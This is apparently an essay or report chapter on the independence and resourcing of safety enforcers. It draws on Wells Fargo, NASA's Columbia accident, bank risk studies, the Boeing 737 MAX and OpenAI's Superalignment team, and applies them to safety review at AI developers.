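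The managers were right about who understood the risk. Regional leaders inside the Community Bank complained for years that the goals produced "junk" accounts. The Community Bank's own statistics also showed a problem: the share of new accounts into which customers paid more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Head office knew less and was not obviously more suspicious. The chief operational risk officer knew of about 1,000 dismissals a year and thought the number low for such a large bank, so moving Russ Anderson's whole staff under her might have changed very little.

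But a business that understands a risk may not want to reduce it. The regional leaders who objected couldn't change the goals, and the people who could change them believed that growth depended on them. One witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending a January sales campaign would hurt sales for the whole year. The financial crisis was also a poor test of the design, because a bad loan eventually loses money for the business that made it, while an unwanted account counted as a sale. Leaving enforcement to the business is much safer when the business will suffer from its own mistakes.

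Allegations and dismissals at the Community Bank peaked at the end of 2013 and then fell, and the share of funded accounts passed 95% by 2016. Most of this happened before the bank moved any risk staff, which could suggest that the business was already fixing the problem. However, the OCC rejected the claim that the record showed misconduct falling, and American Banker reports that executives had taken steps that reduced the number of employees whose misconduct came to light. The improvement, if it was real, also sped up after newspaper coverage, so it isn't good evidence for leaving enforcement to the business.

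### Why the auditors missed it

David Julian, the Chief Auditor, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee, which made him independent by the standards of the three lines model. Yet in December 2013, the month of the second *Los Angeles Times* article, his department rated the Community Bank's system for detecting sales misconduct "Effective".

The auditors checked whether the bank caught employees who cheated, and it caught many. They took the dismissals as a sign that the controls worked and didn't ask why so many employees were cheating. In 2012 they examined whether the pay plans encouraged misconduct, but they mainly read the plans and didn't interview any of the bankers paid under them. Until 2014 they relied on branch reviews by the Community Bank's own quality team instead of inspecting branches themselves. So although Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, had no authority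 over the auditors, her business supplied much of their evidence.

They also thought finding the underlying cause was someone else's job. Bacon emailed senior auditors in July 2012 about a "spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters", and nobody followed it up. One recipient assumed that Bacon was following it up. Auditors told the Wells Fargo directors that finding root causes was up to the business. The chief operational risk officer thought sales practices belonged to the businesses, the lawyers, the personnel department, the investigators and the auditors. Her colleagues in the central risk department didn't put anyone in charge of sales practices until 2015. Having three lines of defence may have made this easier, since people in each one could assume that another was dealing with the problem.

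Capture seems to have played a part too. Paul McLinko, who led the audits of the Community Bank, reported to Julian, not to Tolstedt. But another *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (OCC, 2025), on the two auditors, cites an email in which he wanted the Community Bank to see his team as "more of a partner" than an auditor. He promised Tolstedt and Russ Anderson that they would find no surprises in reports to board committees, and he let Russ Anderson make changes to a draft audit report. Auditors need cooperation from the people they audit, and letting them correct factual mistakes is sensible. McLinko's promise went further, because it gave the Community Bank some influence over how the board heard bad news, even though audit had a solid reporting line to the board.

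Julian also had a chance to affect Russ Anderson's pay. He sat, without a vote, on a committee that reviewed how well senior executives managed risk. In 2016 the committee rated the Community Bank's executives satisfactory on sales practices and recommended cutting Russ Anderson's pay by 4%, or $9,100. The OCC faulted Julian for not raising three pieces of bad news he knew about, including a poor rating from his own department. He answered that he had no vote and that other members knew the same facts. The proposed penalty for poor risk management was very small and came long after the bank's board had begun to worry.

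### The cases against the three officers

The OCC charged Russ Anderson, Julian and McLinko in January 2020. After a 38-day hearing and years of argument, the acting comptroller ordered large penalties in January 2025. All three appealed, and the OCC settled for far less.

| Officer | Order of January 2025 | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Russ Anderson | $10 million and a ban from banking | No fine or ban, October 2025 |
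| Julian | $7 million | $100,000, April 2025 |
| McLinko | $1.5 million | $50,000, April 2025 |

The OCC (2025) also issued personal cease-and-desist orders against the two auditors, and a November notice from the OCC (2025) lists one against Russ Anderson. She may work at a bank again if she shows its president or chief executive her consent order. That order "replaced and superseded" the earlier decision against her, according to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025).

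The settlements don't establish who was right. Russ Anderson's lawyers say the case never had merit. Christopher McNeil, the retired judge who heard it, guessed in his interview with American Banker that the OCC expected little support from the federal appeals courts. The OCC maintains that it had good grounds for all its actions.

The fines are a weak deterrent to other enforcers, though. Julian's was less than 1% of the more than $12 million he earned from the bank between 2012 and 2016. Loughlin, who settled earlier, paid $1.25 million. The bank punished Russ Anderson more harshly than the regulator eventually did. It dismissed her for cause in February 2017, and the OCC says that millions of dollars of her pay went back to the bank.

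### New reporting lines and the asset cap

In 2016 Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk employees from its businesses to the central risk department and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. Group risk officers now reported to the Chief Risk Officer, so the head of a business no longer supervised the person checking it.

Wells Fargo abolished its retail sales goals at about the same time, on 1 October 2016. The directors thought the only certain way to end sales abuses was to stop using sales goals and incentives to pressure staff. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any later improvement came from the new reporting lines. Those lines would have made Russ Anderson independent of Tolstedt but not of Stumpf, since the Chief Risk Officer had answered to him as chief executive, and he called Tolstedt the "best banker in America".

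Putting the risk staff under a different boss was evidently not enough to fix the bank's risk management. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's parent company, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until the bank had improved its governance and risk management and an outside party had reviewed the changes. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee later concluded that the bank's leaders had failed to repair the damage after 2016 and that the bank still lacked some of the industry's most common risk-management practices.

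The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025. After a second outside review, it ended the rest of the 2018 action on 5 March 2026, leaving the bank without a public consent order for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

A bank can pay a fine and carry on as before, but the cap kept costing Wells Fargo money for as long as its risk management fell short. This gave the chief executive, to whom the risk officers ultimately answered, a strong reason to want them to be effective, which no reporting line inside the bank could have done. Even so, the Federal Reserve (2026) writes that the whole repair took nearly a decade, although Wells Fargo moved most of its risk staff within about a year.

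## Independence of resources: how enforcement is starved

An enforcer can have all the authority that Wells Fargo's risk officers lacked and still be unable to do its job. A safety team with the authority to block any release can do little if it has no computing time and only last month's model. An enforcer has independence of resources when the component it polices can't deprive it of the budget, skilled staff, or access to systems and data that it needs. At an AI developer, it also needs computing power, because testing a large model means running it many thousands of times.

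An enforcement team with a generous budget can still fail to hire anyone who understands the model, or wait weeks for permission to test it. Wells Fargo's risk budget was growing even while its sales scandal went on.

### Why starvation is hard to see

An enforcement team can be starved of resources without anyone acting improperly. Capture usually requires an improper act, such as removing an embarrassing figure from a board presentation, and there may be emails about it. But a manager who refuses a safety team ten more testers can truthfully say that every team wants ten more people. The team stays on the organisation chart, and the policy still requires its approval. Skipped checks produce no bad findings, so from a distance they look the same as checks that found nothing wrong.

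A company can underfund enforcement without making a decision that anyone could object to. If it doubles the number of models it releases and keeps the safety budget the same, it halves the money available for each review. Complaints from the enforcer don't prove that it is underfunded, because nearly every department believes it is short of money.

Starvation can also lead to capture. If the safety team has to ask the product team for staff and computing time, the product team can reward a lenient review by granting the next request. In the earlier worked example, this would raise k, the share of the agent's spending on favours that reaches the supervisor as value.

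### NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) put as much blame on NASA's organisation as on the foam. NASA at first told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of trouble, but they found that safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam strike and said very little. The report attributed this to "a lack of capability and resources independent of the Shuttle Program".

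NASA's programmes, including the Shuttle, bought safety services from the safety organisation at each space centre. A programme's budget therefore affected how much checking it could buy, and the Shuttle programme decided for itself how much it needed. The safety staff depended on the programmes for their livelihoods.

NASA had long known about this problem. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with its own authority and enough staff. NASA created one at headquarters, but safety work across the agency still depended on the programmes and centres for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation and called for central funding, which NASA didn't introduce. The 1993 committee on the Shuttle's software found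 the same problem at the Johnson Space Center.

In the 1990s NASA tried to save money by handing most Shuttle operations to a single contractor and cutting mandatory inspection points by more than half. In November 1996 its outside safety panel concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. But three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that cost-cutting was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk.

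By 2003 some of the signs were easy to count:

- The manager of the Shuttle programme, who was responsible for its overall safety, had a safety staff of one.
- One official at the Johnson Space Center held four overlapping safety roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.
- NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 components whose failure would destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew, and nobody had reviewed more than 36% of those waivers in ten years.

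These shortages limited what safety staff could do in a meeting. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the staff could either approve the programme's analysis without much scrutiny or argue against people who almost always had more information and better tools. Engineers also lacked information during Columbia's last flight. The team assessing the damage asked for pictures of the Shuttle in orbit, but programme managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the Shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it.

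No one can know whether a better-funded safety office would have saved the crew. Foam had been hitting Shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The safety staff might have believed the same thing even with more money, but they could at least have tested it. After the accident, the investigators tested how well the wing panels withstood an impact, and they thought NASA's own safety experts should have had the authority to run such tests beforehand.

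### Separate funding at NASA since 2003

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority for the Shuttle. The authority would set the technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. The headquarters safety office would also get its own resources and direct command of the Shuttle's safety staff. To make backsliding harder, the Board wanted NASA to report its progress to Congress every year as part of the budget review.

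Most of the precedents were military. The US Navy's submarine safety programme was relatively immune to budget pressure, and its nuclear reactor programme had run for 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Air Force paid the Aerospace Corporation, a separate research organisation, to verify that rockets were ready. Air Force launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The rockets and the customers also differed, so independent checking may explain only some of the gap.

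NASA followed much of this advice. By April 2005 it had set up an "independently funded authority" to enforce technical requirements, according to Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005). At first, selected experts charged this work to a fund that the programmes didn't control. In 2006 a new administrator moved the role into the existing engineering departments, but the funding rule stayed in place. Under NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, from about 2008, programmes don't pay the people who hold technical authority, and the working-level engineers whom a programme does pay can't hold it.

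This is an improvement, but it has two limits. Few people hold technical authority, and they depend on the programme's own engineers for detailed analysis, so much of what they know still comes from work the programme pays for. A programme manager can also usually go ahead "at risk" while a technical authority's objection goes up to more senior officials.

NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) reviewed whether the agency was still doing what the investigators had intended. It kept the separate funding and told the chief financial officer to work out the minimum that NASA should fund independently and to look for gaps. It is a little surprising that NASA still needed to do this 15 years after the accident.

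Separate funding also gives no protection against cuts to the whole agency. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that in February 2026 NASA's outside safety panel listed adequate resourcing among four principles for technical authority. The panel worried that staff departures, changes of leadership and uncertain budgets could weaken oversight. Shuttle managers could no longer cut the budget of the people checking the Shuttle, but Congress and the White House could still cut everyone's. An AI developer's safety team faces the same risk if the company runs short of cash, whoever controls the team's budget.

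### Evidence from 72 banks

NASA is one organisation, and investigators went looking for its faults after a disaster. A comparison of many organisations, including those where nothing went wrong, would be more convincing. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, made one for American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. They studied 72 listed companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and gave each a yearly score for the strength and independence of its risk management. The score combines six facts:

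- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the chief risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

Ellul and Yerramilli used principal component analysis to avoid choosing the weights themselves. This statistical method finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in the six variables as possible. They compared the score with tail risk, the danger of very large losses, which they measured as a company's average share-price fall on its worst 5% of trading days each year. For the average company, that fall was 4.7%.

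Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next, after adjustments for size, financing and other characteristics. This held within individual companies over time, so lasting differences between cautious and reckless banks can't fully explain it.

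However, a change in a bank's caution might explain the link between stronger risk management and lower risk. A chief executive who became more cautious could promote the bank's risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year, and the promotion would then appear to have reduced the risk. Some evidence suggests that banks' attitudes to risk drive both. Companies with high tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower risk management scores over the next decade, and didn't strengthen their risk management more than others did. The bias could also run the other way, since a bank planning to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer first, which would make good risk officers look ineffective. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further statistical tests and concluded that changing attitudes to risk couldn't account for the whole result, though they also wrote that the explanations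 are very difficult to tell apart.

The score also leaves out resources, since none of its six parts counts staff, money, computers or access to data. They measure how important the risk officer is and whether the board is paying attention. Even the pay figure is often an estimate, because companies had to publish pay only for their top five executives, and the chief risk officer was among them in about a fifth of cases. The study is decent evidence that banks with powerful risk officers tend to be safer, but it supports the same conclusion about well-funded risk officers only indirectly, on the reasonable assumption that an important executive can get a budget more easily.

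### The questions American prosecutors ask

Prosecutors do ask about resources directly. They use the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) to judge a company's efforts to obey the law when they decide whether to charge it and on what terms to settle. Under the heading of autonomy and resources, they ask, in substance:

- Do compliance staff have enough people and money to audit, analyse and act on what they find?
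- Has the company refused their requests for resources, and on what grounds?
- Can they get the data they need in time, and what stands in the way?
- How do their pay, rank and resources compare with those of other important departments, and how often do they leave?
- Can they go directly to the board or its audit committee?
- Is the technology that the company uses to find business opportunities much better than the technology it uses to detect risks?

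The September 2024 revision added questions about data access, according to an annotated copy from NAVEX (2024), a compliance software company. The question comparing technology is also fairly new, and it is probably the most useful of these for AI. Nobody knows how much computing power a safety team ought to have in absolute terms, but it is much easier to find out whether the researchers building a model have the company's strongest internal AI system while the people testing it have only an older one.

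The comparison has no pass mark and shouldn't have one. Checking a model normally costs far less than training it, so a large gap in spending may be sensible. A gap in the quality of tools or the speed of access is harder to excuse. The U.S. Department of Justice asks these questions only after it suspects a crime, and releasing a poorly tested model often isn't a crime. But a board or an internal auditor could ask them every year.

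### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It made the team an unusually specific promise of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team did research and had no power over releases, so it wasn't an enforcement layer, but a company could break a promise of computing power to its enforcers in the same way.

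Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources in reporting that the team never received close to 20%. Its computing power came out of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between these reviews, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary of it, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

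The promise was specific enough to attract press coverage but too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have kept the promise while giving the team almost nothing for three years.

The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units that month and 400 two years later. Twenty units would then be 5% of the total, and five units would be 1.25%.

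The team's share of compute also depended heavily on one person. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who led the team with Jan Leike, had enough standing to argue for it. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he stopped working at the company after Altman returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, although another said it had existed from the start. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

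Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers had left by August, including another cofounder, John Schulman. OpenAI told US senators that summer that the 20% had been for safety work across the company. That reading is possible, but it makes the promise even harder to check, because much ordinary product work also makes a model safer. The four-year period runs until July 2027, but the team that the promise helped to launch lasted less than a year.

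A better promise would specify the number of chip-hours, the timetable and which work counts. It would also let the team use its share without approval from the executives who want the same chips for something else.

### Measuring starvation

When enforcement is denied resources, there is often little written evidence of it, so somebody has to look for it in numbers. A developer could track four signs fairly easily.

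| Sign | What to count | How the number can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled posts | Vacant enforcement posts as a share of approved ones, and how long they stay vacant | Management abolishes the posts, or one person fills several |
| Review time per release | Hours of work between getting the final model and the decision | Earlier testing or better tools may have made a short review adequate |
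| Share of systems covered | Completed checks divided by the checks the policy requires | The team does the easy checks and leaves the important ones |
| Requests refused | Share of requests for staff, computing power, data or access that managers refuse or delay | The team has stopped asking |

NASA would have done badly on at least the first and third of these in 2003, and the Superalignment team's record of refused requests would have shown a problem within months. The same counts apply to a board committee such as OpenAI's, which can examine very little without its own staff.

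Review time and coverage need to appear together, because a company can hide a shortage in one by protecting the other. If a team has H hours for N releases, reviews a share c of them, and spends h hours on each review, then

c × h = H / N

Suppose a company has 20 releases a month and ten reviewers, each with 120 useful hours a month. That is 1,200 hours in all, or 60 per release. If the company doubles its releases to 40 and hires two more reviewers, the total rises to 1,440 hours, but that is only 36 per release. The team can review every release for 36 hours, or review 60% of them for the full 60 hours and skip the rest. The company can truthfully report full coverage in the first case, an unchanged standard of review in the second, and a 20% increase in the safety budget in both.

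Better tools could make a 36-hour review as good as a 60-hour one used to be. A second team could test this by repeating a sample of the reviews at full length and counting what the short ones missed, like the back-checks in Gujarat. Internal audit is well placed to collect all these figures, since the safety team has a reason to exaggerate its shortages and the product team has a reason to deny them.

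The rule for unfinished reviews probably matters more than any of the figures. If a release can go ahead without a finished review, the product team gains from an under-resourced enforcer, but if it has to wait, the shortage delays the product team and gives it a reason to want more reviewers. The Columbia investigators similarly found that engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was in danger, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Making releases wait creates pressure for shorter reviews, so a developer that adopts this rule needs to monitor review hours closely.

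## The case against separation

The fifth premise of the argument for separation was that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Critics raise four objections, each with some merit: outsiders know too little, builders stop worrying about safety once another team is responsible for it, separate departments come to focus on paperwork, and people with real power ignore those departments.

### Outsiders know less

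Knowing which training data the team removed, what odd behaviour it saw in early versions and which fixes it tried and abandoned helps a checker judge whether a model is safe to release. Much of this is never written down. People who work beside the researchers pick it up in conversation, while an outside team gets whatever summary the researchers choose to write. An embedded checker can also object to a design in its first week, when changing it takes little work. An outsider who finds the same fault just before launch has to ask the company to throw away months of work.

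Separation may leave an enforcer with less skill as well as less information. Most of the people best able to find faults in an advanced model could get jobs building one, and a department that never builds anything will have trouble hiring them. Those it does hire may not keep up as methods change.

Wells Fargo's managers defended decentralised risk management on much the same grounds, and they were right that the people closest to the business understood its risks best. But a company can decide where a checker works separately from who employs her. Her knowledge depends mostly on where she sits and what she can see, and much less on who sets her pay. A safety tester can keep her desk and her access to the model while the board's risk committee takes over her appraisal. The argument therefore counts strongly against moving enforcers away from the work they check, but only weakly against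 changing who they report to.

### Safety as someone else's job

People who know that a colleague will check their work may check it less carefully themselves. Suppose a model has 100 faults and its builders, working alone, catch 90. The company then adds a separate review team, and the builders relax and catch only 70. If the reviewers catch 60% of the remaining 30, they find 18, and 12 faults reach the public, two more than before the review team was added. Builders who never meet the reviewers may also learn little from what the reviewers find, and so repeat the same mistakes.

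Different numbers could easily reverse the result. If the builders slip only to 80, the same reviewers leave 8 faults. A reviewer who works beside the builders might make them relax too, so the problem comes partly from having a second check at all.

The usual remedy is to leave responsibility for the risk with the builders. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, an explainer from December 2020, treats managing risk as part of first-line work even when specialists help. A developer could help enforce this principle by counting each fault that reviewers find as a mark against the team that let it through. That would also give builders a reason to hide faults, so it works best if the reviewers run their own tests.

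### Paperwork

A department that knows little about the work it checks can still check documents. It can confirm that a risk assessment exists, that the right person signed it and that every box is filled in. Builders soon learn which wording gets approved. The records look excellent, and managers above both teams believe somebody has examined the risk when the department has only checked the paperwork.

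The British Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards after the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in revenue, and much of the system had turned into box-ticking.

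The IIA (2020) dropped "defense" from the name of its Three Lines of Defense model, explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about protection. Its explainer reports complaints that the word "lines" suggested silos. The IIA allows organisations to blend first- and second-line roles, and says that independence "does not mean isolation". It again stressed collaboration between the lines in its 2026 revision.

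This is weak evidence that separation had gone too far. The IIA represents internal auditors, and one of the complaints it lists is that the old model restricted them. Some compliance officers thought the revision weakened them. McCarthy (2020), who was head of compliance at Computershare, a financial services company, argued in *Independence of the Compliance Function* that the revision fell short on that independence. The British commission's complaints about blurred responsibilities and low standing also suggest that the banks' checkers had too little independence.

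A more direct remedy for box-ticking is to make checkers examine the thing itself, as the back-checks in Gujarat did. Checkers can do that without working for the people they check.

### An enforcer that people can ignore

An independent safety team may have no power except to write memos, and its distance from the project gives managers an excuse to disregard the memos. Wells Fargo's Chief Risk Officer, for example, was independent of the Community Bank but had no power over it. A respected engineer inside the project might change more decisions without any formal authority.

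Even giving the enforcer stop authority may not be enough, as Landier, Sraer and Thesmar show in *Financial Risk Management* (2009). In their model, a trader picks one of two assets and a risk manager approves or rejects the purchase. The assets have the same average value, but asset 1 is riskier, with larger gains and losses. Before choosing, the trader sees a signal about which asset is likely to pay off. The bank wants the trader to follow the signal, but the trader shares in gains and not in losses, and so prefers asset 1.

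The risk manager sees the same signal as the trader. After the trader chooses, the risk manager also learns the cost of the capital needed and approves only if his own expected gain exceeds that cost. If he earns no more from asset 1 than from asset 2, he is less likely to approve asset 1 when the signal points to asset 2. The trader foresees this and might not propose asset 1, so the veto works mainly by changing what the trader asks for.

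Call the probability that the signal is right p. The trader earns g₁ if asset 1 pays off and g₂ if asset 2 does, and the risk manager earns h₁ or h₂. To keep the algebra simple, suppose the chance of approval is proportional to the risk manager's expected gain. When the signal favours asset 2, the trader follows it if

p × (p × h₂) × g₂ > (1 − p) × ((1 − p) × h₁) × g₁

Each side multiplies the chance that the asset pays off, the risk manager's willingness to approve it, and the trader's reward. Rearranging gives

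g₁ / g₂ < (p / (1 − p))² × h₂ / h₁

The ratio g₁/g₂ measures how strongly the trader's pay favours the risky asset. Without a risk manager, the trader would follow the signal only if that ratio were below p / (1 − p).

| Arrangement | Signal is right | Trader follows it if g₁/g₂ is below |
|---|---|---|
| No risk manager | 70% | 2.33 |
| Risk manager earns the same from either asset | 70% | 5.44 |
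| Risk manager earns twice as much from asset 1 | 70% | 2.72 |
| Risk manager earns the same from either asset | 60% | 2.25 |

In this example, an independent risk manager more than doubles the temptation the bank can withstand. Most of that benefit disappears if the manager shares in the trader's gains. But if the trader earns six times as much from the risky asset, independence fails too, because the trader does better by proposing the wrong asset and hoping for approval. Riskier assets and noisier information also make failure more likely.

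Traders can also undermine a risk manager's independence by offering him a lucrative job on the trading floor in return for lax supervision. Landier and colleagues find that this collusion defeats independence more often as the gap between the two sides' rewards grows. Keeping the risk manager's pay flat helps make him independent, but it also widens that gap.

One remedy in the paper is to charge more for capital when the information suggests the purchase is a bad one. In the model, a high enough charge always works. In practice, the information may be poor, and a firm may not adjust its charge, as when the Swiss bank UBS passed its cheap funding on to its businesses regardless of how they used it.

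The paper is theoretical, with a few anecdotes from the financial crisis, but its logic also applies to a safety team that can block a release. If a launch is worth enough to the product team, the team will submit a doubtful model and hope it passes. Unreliable tests of dangerous capabilities make this gamble more attractive. A developer in that position might do more to prevent this by cutting the product team's launch bonus than by making the safety team even more independent.

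### Why the FAA relied on Boeing's employees

The Boeing 737 MAX is a difficult case for both sides. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had certified the aircraft in 2017, after Boeing employees did much of the checking on its behalf.

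The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes in detail how this happened. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They investigated delegation only at Boeing, so the report can't show whether other manufacturers did better.

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and regulators elsewhere do it too. They delegate because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best and because the volume of work is large. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The safety record under this system was also strong, with one passenger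 death on American airlines between 2010 and 2018.

The FAA had changed how it delegated checks, though. It used to appoint individual engineers, who might work for the manufacturer but dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that let experienced companies choose and manage the checkers themselves. Boeing's managers and advisers then stood between the checkers and the FAA's experts, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that checkers used to expect to lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and he thought that safeguard had gone.

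The FAA was supposed to review new and safety-critical designs itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including work on MCAS safety documents that it had originally kept.

### What Boeing's checkers didn't pass on

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated checkers who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme later told the House committee that they didn't consider it a significant issue.

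The committee also found four matters that checkers knew about and, as far as it could tell, didn't pass on to the FAA:

- In 2013 a checker agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Calling it a new function might have meant more certification work and pilot training.
- A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Four checkers knew of the test.
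- In 2016 a checker asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments.
- In 2017 a checker knew that a warning of disagreement between two sensors didn't work on most of the fleet. The aircraft's certification required the warning, although it wasn't safety-critical.

Boeing disputes the first of these, saying its team decided to keep using the name MCAS. The meeting record shows the team meant to use the name internally and describe the system differently to outsiders. The committee accepts that not all four cases broke FAA rules. Checkers often had no duty to report a concern, and a colleague's reassurance could end the matter.

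Pressure explains only part of the failure. Repeated activation of MCAS contributed to both crashes, and a checker inside Boeing had asked about it two years before the first crash. Another asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger the system. Being close to the work helped them ask the right questions, as defenders of integration would predict. But the answers came from Boeing colleagues with a schedule to keep, and the regulator never heard the questions.

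### Could the FAA have done without them?

The FAA was independent of Boeing in law, but it lacked the people and knowledge to replace Boeing's checkers. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new and inexperienced engineers. The panel thought the FAA engineers reviewing the MAX might have lacked the insight to assess it because they had been so little involved.

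In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

More direct checking by the FAA wouldn't necessarily have been good checking. Boeing's safety assessment of the lithium batteries on its 787 did not consider the worst effects of a battery fire, and the FAA's review missed the omission. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA oversight of delegated work often picked up minor problems such as paperwork errors, much as critics of separate enforcers would expect. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons", and FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including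 in a dispute over the MAX's rudder cables.

Part of this weakness came from delegation itself. As the FAA handed over more work, its engineers saw less of the aircraft and became less able to judge it, which made further delegation more sensible. An AI regulator or safety team that always relies on the developer's own testers could lose its expertise in the same way. The international panel thought FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger of MCAS if they had known its details, so the MAX doesn't show that outsiders can never understand a complex product.

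### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Aircraft manufacturers choose the checkers, but the FAA must approve them and assign its own specialists to advise them. The law bars supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners from interfering with the checkers' work. It also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. Finally, it limits the delegation of critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

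The act also required a panel of experts to study how delegation was working. According to the panel's report, which drew on more than 250 interviews and which the FAA published in 2024, some of Boeing's checkers doubted that they could raise concerns openly without retaliation. Boeing had restructured the management of its checking unit, which reduced the opportunities for interference. But AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* reports that retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings. CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024) adds that some checkers said managers had treated them differently or reassigned them.

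That April, SPEEA (2024), a union that represents Boeing engineers, said that two delegated engineers had resisted heavy pressure and then received damaging performance reviews. It left open whether this was formally retaliation.

In the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone. It has since moved back towards delegation. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, it restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). These certificates clear individual aircraft for flight, not new designs, so mistakes in issuing them are probably easier to contain.

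### Safety researchers inside model development

AI developers have their own version of the argument from expertise. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers can hardly study them without access to such systems. It also pointed out that some safety methods work only on large models. On this view, safety researchers have to work where people are building the most advanced models.

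Safety also depends partly on how a developer trains a model. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, may involve changing its training data and how the developer rewards its answers. A separate team that receives the finished model can test the refusals but has missed the best chance to improve them. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, it told Bloomberg that it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its research.

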